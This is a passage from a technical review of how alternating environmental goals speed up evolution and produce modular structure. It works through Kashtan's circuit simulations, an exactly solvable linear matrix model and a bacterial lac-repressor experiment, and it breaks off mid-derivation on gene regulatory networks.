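If $\alpha$ were one half, for example, a goal that takes 100 times longer than another under fixed conditions would take only 10 times longer under varying ones. Varying conditions can speed up evolution toward easy goals only a little, because a population rarely gets stuck on the way to them.

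In their explanation, changing the goal lets a population escape a local optimum. The four-genotype landscape from the first section can illustrate this if we add a second goal with different fitness values.

| | ab | Ab | aB | AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness under goal 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Fitness under goal 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Under goal 1, a population at ab is trapped. Under goal 2, it moves to Ab and stays there. It never reaches AB under either goal alone. But if goal 2 is followed by goal 1, the population starts at Ab with a fitness of 0.9, and both of its neighbours are fitter, so it can return to ab or continue to AB. The fitness gain is twice as large towards AB, so the population moves there roughly two times out of three. If it returns to ab instead, the next pair of switches gives it another chance.

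Goal 1 still has its fitness valley, but the population has crossed it without any individual having to outcompete fitter ones. Under goal 2, Ab was the fittest genotype, so the population moved to Ab, which lies in the valley. When goal 1 returned, everyone's fitness dropped together, so the drop put no individual at a disadvantage.

Switching goals can also move a population off a plateau. In the XOR example, many circuits always answer "false", and under the AND goal they all score 12, so a population can drift among them for a long time. When the goal switches to OR, their score drops to 4, and any mutation that makes the circuit answer "true" for the right inputs is an improvement. But the population may just move to "always true", which scores 12 under the new goal, so leaving the plateau doesn't necessarily bring it closer to a solution.

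For this reason, the direction in which changing goals push a population matters as much as the push itself. Kashtan and colleagues suggest that modularly varying goals "seem to push populations away from local fitness maxima" and guide them towards modular solutions that adapt easily.

The 2009 linear model gives a more exact account of speed, in terms of eigenvalues. Researchers have also now measured the whole relevant landscape in a laboratory system.

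### Bacterial genes that escape a trap

In *Breaking evolutionary constraint with a trade-off ratchet* (2015), de Vos, Dawid and colleagues tested whether alternating environments open evolutionary paths that are closed in each environment alone. They used the genes that let *E. coli* take in and digest lactose. Without lactose, a repressor protein attaches to a short stretch of DNA called the operator and keeps the genes off, which saves resources. When lactose is present, the repressor lets go and the genes switch on.

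The repressor and operator fit together like a key and a lock. Only two amino acids in the repressor and four bases in the operator determine how specifically they bind. The experimenters chose two working pairs. In the starting pair, MK:acca, the repressor has amino acids M and K and the operator has bases a, c, c and a. The final pair, YQ:tggt, differs at all six positions. Both pairs allow similar gene activity when the genes should be on, but the starting pair is about 20 times worse at keeping them off.

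Six changes produce $2^6 = 64$ genotypes, including the starting and final genotypes, and the changes could occur in $6! = 720$ orders. The experimenters built all 64 genotypes and measured gene activity with and without IPTG, a chemical that makes the repressor release the DNA. They assumed that selection favours high activity when IPTG is present and low activity when it is absent. They counted a path as accessible if every mutation along it was an improvement in the environment at the time.

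None of the 720 paths was accessible in either fixed environment. Every path included at least a threefold loss in the ability that selection favoured, and some losses were about a hundredfold. It took at least two mutations, and most often five, to rise above the earlier level again. Allowing mutations to reverse did not open any paths. The paths were blocked because the repressor and operator have to fit each other. If evolution replaces only one of them, repression becomes 100 to 200 times weaker than in the final pair.

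When the two environments alternated, 148 of the 720 paths (21%) became accessible. One of them begins without IPTG, where a change in the operator (MK:acca to MK:tcca) improves repression, but no further mutation helps. After IPTG is added, a change in the repressor and then another in the operator increase gene activity, leading to MQ:tgca, where the population is stuck again. The repressor now binds weakly, so when IPTG is removed, a compensating mutation can restore binding, after which the population can reach YQ:tggt.

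Most of the gain from start to finish is in repression, but the route includes a period of selection for the opposite ability. More of the accessible paths start in the environment that favours activity (92) than in the one that favours repression (56).

De Vos and colleagues traced the effect to trade-offs between the environments. A mutation that makes the repressor bind more tightly improves repression, but some repressors then stay attached even when IPTG is present, which reduces activity. Of the mutational steps along the 720 paths, 55% improved one ability at the expense of the other. As a result, none of the 3 local optima for repression is also among the 13 for activity, so a population stuck at an optimum in one environment can still improve in the other.

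They then varied the trade-offs in computer-generated random landscapes. Accessible paths were rare when few mutations had opposite effects in the two environments, but practically every landscape had one when at least half of the mutations did. In the measured landscape, 47% of mutations had opposite effects.

How often the environment switched also mattered. In a mathematical model based on the 64 measured genotypes, the population never reached the final pair in a constant environment, and in a switching environment it got there fastest when switches came about as often as new mutations. If switches were much faster, selection acted on an average of the two environments, which also had local optima where the population could get stuck. If they were much slower, the population spent most of its time waiting at a local optimum. The result held for several ways of translating gene activity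 into fitness, but it disappeared if higher activity brought no benefit in the presence of IPTG.

This is good evidence that the mechanism can work with real proteins and DNA, but less direct evidence that evolution uses it. The experimenters reconstructed the paths from measured genotypes rather than watching bacteria follow them, and they inferred fitness from gene activity rather than measuring which strains grew best. In a living population, the same switches can also undo earlier steps, since a mutation that reverses a step may be as favourable as one that continues the path. According to the model, this slows the crossing but does not prevent it.

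In this experiment, the lac repressor and its operator escaped a local optimum without evolving into separate modules. The two environments selected for opposite properties in these same two parts, rather than rewarding different combinations of shared subgoals.

### Speed without modules

If escape is enough to speed up evolution, then goals that change without sharing subgoals should also help. In 2007, Kashtan and colleagues included controls that alternated the main goal with a new random goal each time, with one fixed random goal, or with periods without selection. For the hardest logic-circuit goals, the speedups were as follows.

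| What alternates with the main goal | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Goals with the same subgoals | 95 ± 45 |
| A new random goal each time | 45 ± 20 |
| The same random goal each time | less than 1 |
| No selection | 2.5 ± 2 |

Switching to new random goals made evolution about 45 times faster. This is nearly half the speedup from modularly varying goals, and the two uncertainty ranges overlap. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from changing the goal repeatedly, not from anything the goals have in common.

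Relaxing selection has a much smaller effect. Without selection, a population can drift off a peak in any direction, but the speedup of 2.5 is within the uncertainty of no effect. Escaping a peak seems to require selection for something else, as in the lac experiment, where gene activity had to be favourable for a while before repression could improve.

The result for a single, recurring random goal is harder to explain by escape alone. Switching to this goal also pushes the population away from its current peak, yet evolution was slower than with a fixed goal. A plausible reason is that the push is always towards the same unrelated part of the landscape, so the population loses whatever progress it made towards the main goal in the previous epoch. New random goals push the population in a different direction each time, so at least some of the pushes lead somewhere useful.

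Modularly varying goals also recur, so they should have the same problem. They presumably avoid it because solutions to both goals can share most of their parts. A population moving towards the OR goal doesn't have to lose the XORs it needs for the AND goal. The contrast between 95 and less than 1 is therefore better evidence for the importance of shared subgoals than the contrast between 95 and 45 is.

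The benefits of change also depend on the pair of environments. *The variability of evolvability* (2025) compared populations in changing and static environments in 105 simulated set-ups, each with its own pair of fitness landscapes. The effect of change on the highest fitness reached varied between set-ups, as one would expect if escape depends on where the peaks of the two landscapes lie.

Changing goals can thus speed up evolution without making circuits modular. Kashtan and Alon judged that random changes were not sufficient to produce modular structure, but new random goals still sped up the search considerably. If those faster populations stayed non-modular, escape from local optima explains much of the speedup but little of the modularity. Measuring $Q_m$ in circuits evolved under new random goals would be the clearest test. A value near the 0.12 of fixed-goal circuits would confirm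 that these goals sped up the search without producing modularity, while a value near 0.54 would mean that shared subgoals are not what makes the circuits modular.

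## 2009: A linear model that can be solved exactly

The circuit simulations suggested that both the change of goals itself and the subgoals they share speed up evolution, but circuits are too irregular to show exactly how. Rewiring one gate may change none of a circuit's answers or half of them, and no formula predicts which. To find the reasons for the speedup, Kashtan's thesis therefore uses a model that can be solved with algebra, which Kashtan and colleagues published in 2009.

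As in the 2002 model of Lipson, Pollack and Suh, an organism is a matrix that turns inputs into outputs. In the 2009 model, the matrix elements can take any value, not only −1, 0 and +1, and the goals can all share one modular solution.

### The matrix and its fitness

The $N \times N$ matrix $A$ turns a list of $N$ inputs, $\mathbf{v}$, into a list of $N$ outputs, $A\mathbf{v}$. The inputs might be the amounts of different nutrients, and the outputs the activity of the genes that process them. Kashtan and colleagues treat the inputs and outputs as deviations from a normal level, so they can be negative. They interpret $A$ as the approximate response of a regulatory network near its steady state.

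A goal consists of $k$ inputs, each with a desired output. If the inputs are the columns of a matrix $V$ and the desired outputs are the columns of $U$, then $A$ achieves the goal when $AV = U$. Fitness is

$$F(A) = F_0 - \varepsilon \lVert A \rVert^2 - \lVert AV - U \rVert^2$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert^2$ means the sum of the squares of all the elements. $F_0$ is a constant, which we can set to 0.

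The last term penalises wrong outputs. The middle term is the cost of building the system, weighted by the cost parameter $\varepsilon$. Kashtan and colleagues chose squares because the cost of making proteins in *E. coli* behaves similarly, and they report similar conclusions for other costs, including the sum of absolute values (a claim the next section examines). They keep $\varepsilon$ small, on the grounds that correct outputs matter much more than small savings. The examples below use $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

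A modular structure in this model is a block-diagonal matrix, whose nonzero elements all lie in square blocks along the diagonal. Each group of outputs therefore depends only on its own group of inputs. A goal is modular if some block-diagonal matrix $M$ achieves it, which means $MV = U$. Goals vary modularly if the same $M$, or nearly the same one, achieves all of them. Normalised modularity is 1 for a diagonal matrix, typically above 0.2 for block-diagonal matrices, and about 0 for matrices with evenly spread elements.

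### The best matrix for a fixed goal

At the fittest matrix, a small change in any element leaves fitness unchanged to first order. The slope of $F$ is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial A} = -2\varepsilon A - 2(AV - U)V^{T}$$

where $V^T$ is $V$ with its rows and columns exchanged. Setting the slope to zero and collecting the terms in $A$ gives $A(VV^T + \varepsilon I) = UV^T$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Hence

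$$A^* = UV^T\,(VV^T + \varepsilon I)^{-1}$$

The inverse always exists when $\varepsilon$ is positive, and fitness falls away from $A^*$ in every direction. The landscape therefore has exactly one peak.

Take the smallest example, with $N = 2$ and a single pair, $\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{u} = (1, 1)$. Here $VV^T$ and $UV^T$ both consist entirely of ones, and the formula gives

$$A^* = \frac{1}{2+\varepsilon}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}$$

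as $\varepsilon$ becomes small. The identity matrix also turns (1, 1) into (1, 1), and it is perfectly modular. But its squares add up to 2, whereas four halves squared add up to 1. The modular matrix costs $2\varepsilon$ and the fully mixed one only $\varepsilon$, so selection prefers the mixture.

Any first row whose two elements add up to 1 gives the correct first output. These rows form a line in the plane of $a_{11}$ and $a_{12}$, and fitness varies along it only through the small cost term. This line is the plateau from the first section, where two genes had to make 10 units of a product between them. The cost term is smallest at the even split, (1/2, 1/2), and the modular row (1, 0) lies some distance along the line from that point.

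The general case works in the same way. For small $\varepsilon$, if the inputs are linearly independent, the optimum approaches

$$A^* = UV^{+} = M\,VV^{+}, \qquad V^{+} = (V^TV)^{-1}V^T$$

The matrix $VV^+$ is a projection that leaves any linear combination of the goal's input vectors unchanged and reduces any vector perpendicular to all of them to zero. So the solution with the smallest norm is the modular matrix $M$ without the part of each row that never affects an output under this goal.

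In the example, the modular row splits as (1, 0) = (½, ½) + (½, −½). When the input is (1, 1), the second part contributes ½ − ½ = 0 to the output but makes up half of the row's cost. Deleting it leaves the output unchanged and reduces the row to (½, ½), which is not modular.

Deleting part of a row can never increase its sum of squares, so the modular matrix never has a smaller sum of squares than the fixed-goal optimum, though the two can be equal in special cases. For instance, when the input and output are both (1, 0), the optimum has a single nonzero element, at the top left, and does not mix the inputs. Kashtan and colleagues therefore claim only that a constant goal generally leads to a non-modular structure.

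### Adding a second goal

Now the goal alternates between $\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{u} = (1, 1)$ and $\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{u} = (1, -1)$. The second goal by itself also has a mixed optimum, with ½ on the diagonal and −½ elsewhere. The identity matrix achieves both goals.

If switches are so fast that the matrix barely changes in between, only time-averaged fitness matters. With half of the time spent under each goal, it is

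$$\bar F(A) = -\varepsilon\lVert A\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\lVert A\mathbf{v}_1 - \mathbf{u}_1\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\lVert A\mathbf{v}_2 - \mathbf{u}_2\rVert^2$$

Setting the slope to zero as before gives

$$A\left[\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix} + \varepsilon I\right] = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

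The off-diagonal elements cancel, leaving $A(1+\varepsilon)I = I$, so the optimum is

$$A^* = \frac{I}{1+\varepsilon}$$

This matrix is exactly diagonal, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$.

The identity matrix now has a much higher average fitness than the matrix of halves, because the part of each of its rows that was useless under the first goal is what the second goal requires. It makes no errors and has a penalty of $2\varepsilon$ under both goals, so its average fitness is −0.02. The matrix of halves has a penalty of only $\varepsilon$, but under the second goal it outputs (0, 0) instead of (1, −1), which lowers its fitness by 2. Its average is −1.01.

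The two goals do not need equal time. If the first applies for 90% of the time, the best first row is about (0.97, 0.02), and at 99% it is (0.83, 0.16). The result breaks down when one goal's share of time falls to about $\varepsilon$, because the errors under the rare goal then cost no more than the savings. (Kashtan and colleagues print this limit as $1/\varepsilon$, which must be a slip, since a share of time cannot exceed 1.)

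With more dimensions or more goals, we can pool the inputs of all the goals into one matrix. If these inputs span all $N$ dimensions, no part of a row is perpendicular to every input, so deleting any part would change the output for at least one input. The projection becomes the identity matrix, and for small $\varepsilon$ the optimum is $M$ itself.

A 2×2 matrix has four unknown elements, and each of the two goals supplies two equations, so one goal alone leaves infinitely many solutions and both together leave only one. Kashtan and colleagues describe the second goal as extra information that helps evolution find the one structure that satisfies both goals. The XOR circuits have no common solution, as the first section showed, so there the population must keep changing.

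### How fast the matrix evolves

To study speed, Kashtan and colleagues let the matrix climb the slope of the fitness function, with elements changing faster where the slope is steeper:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = r\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial A}$$

The rate $r$ reflects how often mutations arise and spread. They obtained similar results from genetic algorithms with more realistic mutation and selection. If we choose the unit of time so that $r = 1$,

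$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -2A\,(VV^T + \varepsilon I) + 2UV^T$$

Each row evolves independently of the others. The gap between a row and its optimum shrinks exponentially along each eigenvector of $2(VV^T + \varepsilon I)$, at a rate equal to the corresponding eigenvalue. A gap that lies along a single eigenvector therefore keeps its direction as it shrinks.

Suppose a direction $\mathbf{w}$ is perpendicular to every input of the goal. Then $VV^T\mathbf{w} = 0$, so only the cost term acts along it, and its eigenvalue is $2\varepsilon$. With $k$ independent inputs in $N$ dimensions, there are $N - k$ such directions. The proof by Kashtan and colleagues reaches the same count through the characteristic polynomial, which factors as

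$$\det\left[2VV^T + (2\varepsilon - \lambda)I_N\right] = (2\varepsilon-\lambda)^{N-k}\,\det\left[2V^TV + (2\varepsilon-\lambda)I_k\right]$$

The first factor gives the $N-k$ slow rates. The second gives $k$ rates that remain large as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, because $V^TV$ has full rank.

If the pooled inputs span all $N$ dimensions, no direction is perpendicular to all of them. Under rapid switching, then, no eigenvalue equals $2\varepsilon$. The rates in the two-dimensional example, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, are:

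| | Along (1, 1) | Along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| First goal only | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| Second goal only | 0.02 | 4.02 |
| Rapid switching | 2.02 | 2.02 |

Under each goal, evolution is slow in the direction where it is fast under the other. Switching between the goals averages their rates, which raises the slowest rate from 0.02 to 2.02. At the higher rate, a gap shrinks to 37% of its size in half a unit of time instead of 50 units. Kashtan and colleagues describe this as the plateau of one goal becoming a steep slope under the other.

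Under a fixed goal, nearly all of the time goes into reducing the penalty for large elements in a matrix that already works. Suppose the first row starts at (0.9, −0.7) and the goal is (1, 1). After one unit of time the row is at about (1.27, −0.29), which gives an output of 0.98, close to the required 1. But after 50 units it is only at (0.79, 0.20), and it takes about 200 units to reach (0.51, 0.48). The circuit simulations, by contrast, measured time only until the first perfect circuit, so the two kinds of speedup are not quite the same.

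The model's speedup, measured by the slowest rates, is about $1/\varepsilon$. In the example it is 101 when $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 1,001 when $\varepsilon = 0.001$. The time needed under varying goals hardly changes between the two cases, so the speedup is proportional to the time needed under a fixed goal, and the exponent $\alpha$ in the previous section's power law is 1. Kashtan and colleagues report 0.7 ± 0.1 for logic circuits and values between 0.7 and 1.0 across their simulated systems, and they take this as agreement. The agreement depends on calling a goal harder when $\varepsilon$ is smaller. A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes the savings less important and progress along the plateau slower, but it doesn't make the correct outputs harder to find.

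The speedup also requires goals that differ enough. In two dimensions, if each goal has one input of the same length as before and the angle between the two inputs is $\theta$, the slowest rate under rapid switching is

$$\lambda_{\min} = 2\,(1 - \cos\theta + \varepsilon)$$

At 90 degrees this rate is 2.02, as in the example. At 10 degrees it is only 0.05, two and a half times the fixed-goal rate. The two inputs still span both dimensions, so the theorem holds, but similar goals provide almost the same information.

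### How long an epoch can be

Real epochs take time, during which the matrix adapts to the current goal and loses what only the other goal requires. Kashtan and colleagues find that modularly varying goals keep their advantage as long as the epoch length $E$ is shorter than the time needed to evolve under a fixed goal, which is roughly $1/\varepsilon$. We can use their equations to calculate how modularity declines as $E$ approaches this limit.

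Write the first row as $x(1, 1) + y(1, -1)$, so that $a_{11} = x + y$ and $a_{12} = x - y$. The modular row (1, 0) has $x = y = ½$. While the goal is (1, 1), selection restores $x$ at the fast rate of 4.02, but nothing requires $y$, and it decays:

$$y(E) = y(0)\,e^{-2\varepsilon E}$$

When the goal switches to (1, −1), selection quickly restores $y$, and $x$ starts to decay instead. After many switches, the first row at the end of a (1, 1) epoch is as follows.

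| Epoch length $E$ | Share of $y$ that remains | First row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | (0.98, 0.01) |
| 10 | 82% | (0.90, 0.09) |
| 50 | 37% | (0.68, 0.31) |
| 100 | 14% | (0.56, 0.43) |

At $E = 10$, the matrix stays largely modular. At $E = 100$, it is close to the mixed optimum by the time the goal changes, and it then performs badly. Its first output for the input (1, −1) should be 1 but is 0.13, compared with 0.81 at $E = 10$.

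Even with long epochs, the matrix becomes modular temporarily after each switch. When the goal switches at $E = 100$, $y$ recovers within about one unit of time, before $x$ has time to decay. The first row moves from (0.56, 0.43) to about (0.98, 0.00), which makes the matrix almost perfectly modular. The matrix then drifts towards the other mixed optimum for the rest of the epoch, so an experimenter would find modules just after a switch but very little modularity just before one.

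Kashtan and colleagues write that the system "remembers" the previous goal. This memory consists only of the matrix elements that the previous goal required, which selection removes slowly, at the rate $2\varepsilon$. The same small eigenvalue that makes evolution slow under a fixed goal preserves modularity when the goals alternate.

### Three dimensions

With two dimensions and one pair per goal, almost any goal is modular, because some diagonal matrix usually achieves it. Kashtan and colleagues therefore regard this case as degenerate and use it mainly as an illustration. A three-dimensional example is a better test. Its modular solution is

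$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first output equals the first input, and the second and third outputs are the sum and difference of the second and third inputs. Each goal has two input-output pairs. The first goal's inputs are (1, −1, −1.4) and (0.5, 1.2, −1.9), and the desired outputs are what $M$ produces from them, (1, −2.4, 0.4) and (0.5, −0.7, 3.1). These pairs give six equations for nine unknown matrix elements, so each row can still vary along a line.

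If this goal never changes, the projection formula gives the optimum

$$A^* \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & -0.25 & -0.35 \\ -0.61 & 0.80 & 0.71 \\ 0.10 & 1.03 & -0.95 \end{pmatrix}$$

All nine elements of this matrix are nonzero. The first output should equal the first input, but the matrix computes it from all three inputs, in a combination that happens to be right for both pairs. Kashtan and colleagues give its fitness as −3.7$\varepsilon$, compared with −5$\varepsilon$ for the modular matrix. Most of the difference comes from the first row, which lowers fitness by about $\varepsilon/4$ instead of $\varepsilon$.

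The second goal uses the inputs (1, 1.7, −0.7) and (−0.7, −2.3, −1.1), again with the outputs that $M$ produces. Together, the two goals give 12 equations for nine unknowns. $M$ is the only matrix that satisfies them all, whereas equations chosen at random would contradict each other. Under switching, the matrix converges on $M$ despite $M$'s higher cost. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, rapid switching raises the slowest rate from 0.02 to 0.96, as calculated from these inputs.

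The two lines of solutions cross here at about 41 degrees, rather than at a right angle as in two dimensions, so moving to one line and then to the other no longer leads straight to the modular matrix. If each epoch is long enough for the matrix to reach the current line, but too short for it to drift far along that line, each switch removes about a quarter of the remaining distance to $M$. After ten switches, about 6% of the distance is left.

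Kashtan and colleagues also state that the blocks of the evolved matrix match the blocks in the correlations between inputs and outputs, pooled over all the goals. The match is exact if inputs in different groups are uncorrelated, but it cannot be exact in every case. Over the four pairs of the three-dimensional example, the first and second inputs happen to be correlated, so the first output has a correlation of 0.68 with the second input even though the corresponding entry of $M$ is zero.

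This condition matters for the paper's six-dimensional example, in which two goals, each with two input-output pairs, lead to a block-diagonal matrix. Four inputs cannot span six dimensions, so each row keeps at least two slow directions, and switching does not single out one solution. Whether the lowest-penalty solution is modular then depends on the inputs, and it will be if the inputs in different groups are uncorrelated.

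### Slightly different modules

In the model so far, one matrix achieves every goal perfectly, whereas in the circuit simulations each goal needed a slightly different circuit. To imitate this, Kashtan and colleagues gave the two goals the same blocks but different values within them. In the three-dimensional example, one goal requires the first output to equal the first input, and the other requires it to be $1 + \eta$ times as large, with $\eta = 0.1$. The two modular solutions are then a distance $\eta$ apart.

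They found that evolution quickly reached a modular structure and then alternated between the two versions. The lines of solutions no longer cross, but in this example they pass within 0.04 of each other, close to the modular solutions. For epochs of intermediate length, the equations predict that the first row alternates between about (1.05, −0.02, 0.01) and (1.06, −0.01, −0.02). Each satisfies its own goal, and the elements outside the block are close to zero.

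Epochs must now be long enough for the matrix to move from one version to the other, but short enough that it does not drift to the mixed optimum. Kashtan and colleagues put the lower limit at roughly $\eta/r$, and the upper limit is about $1/\varepsilon$. With $\eta = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $r = 1$, epochs must last between about 0.1 and 100.

The lower limit looks too simple. In the equation of motion, a gap shrinks by the same percentage per unit of time whatever its size, so closing most of it takes a time of order $1/r$ that depends on the fast eigenvalues. A smaller $\eta$ doesn't make adaptation faster, though it makes incomplete adaptation less harmful. Below the lower limit, the matrix settles on a compromise between the two versions that is still nearly modular.

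Kashtan and colleagues conclude from such cases that selection favours the modular structure, although it is suboptimal, because it can adapt rapidly. This interpretation isn't needed to explain the result. The equations describe a single matrix changing towards higher fitness, with no competing lineages that could adapt at different speeds. The matrix ends up near the modular solutions because the two sets of solutions are closest together there.

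### When the goals stop changing

If the switching stops, the modular matrix is no longer at a peak, and it drifts along the line of solutions towards the mixed optimum, where the penalty on its elements is smaller. Kashtan and colleagues found that modularity, averaged over 20 goals, decayed over a time of order $1/\varepsilon$. At the rate $2\varepsilon = 0.02$, the matrix covers half of the distance in 35 units of time. In the three-dimensional example, the first row would by then have moved from (1, 0, 0) to about (0.63, −0.13, −0.18).

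The previous section left open whether modules decay under a fixed goal because tangled designs are fitter or because they are more numerous. In these equations, only fitness matters. The matrix follows the fitness slope exactly, without random drift, so if $\varepsilon$ were 0, a modular matrix would never change. The model therefore shows that a tiny fitness advantage can be enough to destroy modules, but it can't show whether the greater number of tangled designs also contributes.

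Kashtan and colleagues therefore predict that organisms in constant environments will gradually lose their modularity. They cite findings that bacteria in relatively constant niches, such as parasites that live only inside cells, seem to have less modular metabolic networks than bacteria in changeable niches such as soil. They also cite a study in which proteins with a constant role, such as those of the ribosome, typically had fewer separate domains than proteins specific to a few cell types. The bacterial evidence fits the prediction but does not isolate the cause, because parasites inside cells have also lost many genes, which could itself change the structure of the network.

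If the prediction holds, modularly varying goals cannot explain why modules persist where demands stay the same. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010) proposed a mechanism for gene networks that does not depend on environmental change.

### Goals without a common solution

For two goals chosen at random, with three or more dimensions and $N - 1$ pairs each, usually no matrix achieves both. Kashtan and colleagues found that switching between such goals led to what they call evolutionary confusion, in which the matrix achieves neither goal.

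In the paper's example, the two goals conflict only over the first output. For instance, one goal requires it to be 0 for the input (−2.5, 1, 1), and the other requires 1.1 for the input (1.1, 1, 1). Under very fast switching, and ignoring the small cost term, the first row settles at about (0.43, 0.17, 0.68). This row has no modular structure, and its output differs from the desired value by 0.17 to 0.22 for all four inputs.

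According to the equations, this kind of confusion occurs only when epochs are short. Each random goal still has a line of exact solutions, and the matrix approaches the current line quickly. In longer epochs, it would achieve the current goal almost perfectly and then fail again each time the goal switched. Unlike with modularly varying goals, these failures never shrink, because the lines never meet. In this example the lines come within 0.30 of each other, compared with 0.04 for the slightly different modules, so the two cases differ in degree.

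A few sets of goals do have a common solution that happens not to be modular. Suppose one goal turns (1, 1) into (2, 0) and the other turns (1, −1) into (0, 2). Only one matrix achieves both:

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Switching leads to $B$ at the same rate of 2.02 as in the modular example, because the eigenvalues depend only on the inputs in $V$, not on the outputs in $U$. Speed and modularity therefore have separate causes in this model. Convergence is fast when the goals' inputs together span every dimension, and modularity comes from the particular solution that the goals share. Lorenz and colleagues aptly review this work under the heading "templated modularity".

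Kashtan and colleagues suggest that such accidental common solutions may correspond to the mild speedups that random goals sometimes produced in simulations. Common solutions are unlikely to explain the 45-fold speedup that new random goals gave the hardest logic circuits, because a long series of random goals would almost never have one. Escape from local optima is a more plausible explanation, but it cannot occur in a landscape with a single peak.

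## 2009–2018: What the linear model assumes

For every set of goals that leads to a modular matrix in the linear model, infinitely many other sets lead to a non-modular one at the same speed and with the same fitness. The non-modular matrix $B$ at the end of the previous section is therefore not a rare case.

### A common solution need not be modular

Take the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) again, but let the desired outputs come from the matrix

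$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first goal then requires the output (1.4, −0.2) and the second requires (−0.2, −1.4). Under rapid switching, the optimum is $A^* = M/(1+\varepsilon)$, and every rate is 2.02, the same as when the identity matrix was the common solution. A matrix that starts at zero covers 98% of the distance to the optimum in two units of time. But all four elements of the resulting matrix are large. If we weight each link by the size of its element, the raw modularity $Q$ is 0.07, compared with 0.5 for the identity matrix.

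Each of these two goals is modular on its own. A diagonal matrix with 1.4 and −0.2 achieves the first, and one with −0.2 and 1.4 achieves the second, but no diagonal matrix achieves both. So alternating between modular goals selects for modular structure only if the same modular matrix achieves all of them, or nearly so.

The speeds match because $M$ is a rotation, which changes directions but not lengths. For any matrix $A$,

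$$\lVert MA \rVert = \lVert A \rVert, \qquad \lVert MAV - MU \rVert = \lVert AV - U \rVert$$

The rotated matrix $MA$ therefore has the same fitness under the rotated goals as $A$ has under the original ones. For any epoch length, every evolutionary path in the identity example has a rotated copy here. The fitness function does not distinguish a path that ends in zeros from one that doesn't.

The equation of motion doesn't distinguish them either, because it lets all the elements change equally easily. Real mutations act on particular genes and links, and the result may depend on how they do so. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues studied this possibility in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (2013).

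Kashtan and colleagues concede that such cases exist but treat them as special. How special they are depends on how many input-output pairs the goals specify. Suppose there are $g$ goals with $k$ pairs each. If $gk$ is at most $N$ and all the inputs are linearly independent, a common solution exists whatever the outputs are. If $gk$ is larger than $N$ and the inputs span all $N$ dimensions, a common solution exists only if the outputs satisfy $N(gk - N)$ equations.

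In two dimensions with one pair per goal, any two goals with independent inputs share a solution, which is usually not diagonal. In the three-dimensional examples, three further equations must hold for two goals to share a solution, so random goals almost always conflict. The paper's six-dimensional example, however, has only four pairs in total, so two random goals of that size would share infinitely many solutions, and switching between the goals would cause no confusion.

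Varying goals therefore select for modularity provided that the goals have a modular solution in common, because switching selects for whatever achieves all of them. The model explains how modularity in the environment could lead to modularity in an organism, but it assumes that the environment is modular. Similarly, Kashtan and colleagues describe evolved modularity as an internal representation of the modularity in the world.

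The condition is arguably realistic. A long series of unrelated demands would almost never have a common solution, so if one exists, there is probably a reason. Separate causes in the environment, such as temperature and food supply, are a plausible reason, but there could be others. If two nutrients always reacted with each other in the same way, successive environments could share a solution that had to account for the reaction, and switching would preserve that link too.

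### Meeting all the goals at once

The average fitness under rapid switching is also the fitness of an organism that meets both inputs in every generation, with each counting half. Nothing needs to change over time. If we combine the pairs from the identity example into one fixed goal and give both full weight, the optimum is

$$A^* = \frac{I}{1+\varepsilon/2}$$

and every rate is 4.02.

Alternation can be worse than presenting the goals together. With epochs of length 100, the first row was at (0.56, 0.43) by the end of an epoch, whereas under the combined goal it stays at (0.995, 0) indefinitely. The model requires a wide enough range of inputs, and changing goals are only one way to provide it. This limits the prediction that organisms in constant environments lose their modularity, since an environment can be constant across generations and still present many different inputs within each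 lifetime.

Kashtan and colleagues list this as a limitation, saying that nonlinear systems cannot meet different goals simultaneously. A nonlinear system cannot meet the two XOR goals simultaneously because they contradict each other, and no matrix could meet contradictory goals either. But a nonlinear system can meet several goals with the same genotype if it starts from different conditions under each goal.

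Espinosa-Soto and Wagner studied such a case in 2010. They evolved regulatory networks of ten genes, each either active (+1) or inactive (−1). The activity of gene $i$ at the next time step is

$$s_i(t+1) = \sigma\Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\, s_j(t)\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ gives +1 if the sum is positive and −1 otherwise. The element $a_{ij}$ is +1 if gene $j$ activates gene $i$, −1 if it represses it and 0 if it has no effect. A network is fit if it settles into a required activity pattern even when it starts from a disturbed version of that pattern.

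They ran 200 populations of 100 networks. For the first 500 generations, selection favoured networks that produced pattern I. For the next 1,500, it favoured networks that could produce both pattern I and pattern II from different starting conditions, such as might occur in different parts of a body. Five genes had the same state in both patterns, and the other five had opposite states.

Modularity increased in most populations. In one example, normalised modularity rose from −0.1 to 0.7, and the two modules were the five genes that kept their state and the five that switched. In a longer experiment with 100 populations, the higher modularity lasted at least 10,000 more generations. Modularity did not rise when selection favoured only pattern I or when there was no selection.

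In their explanation, links between the two groups interfere with one pattern or the other. We can see this from the update rule. Let $S$ be the total influence on a gene from genes that keep their state, and $D$ the influence in pattern I from genes that switch. The gene receives $S + D$ in pattern I and $S - D$ in pattern II. If $s$ is its state in pattern I, and we ignore sums that are exactly zero, then

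$$\text{to keep its state: } sS > |D| \qquad\qquad \text{to switch: } sD > |S|$$

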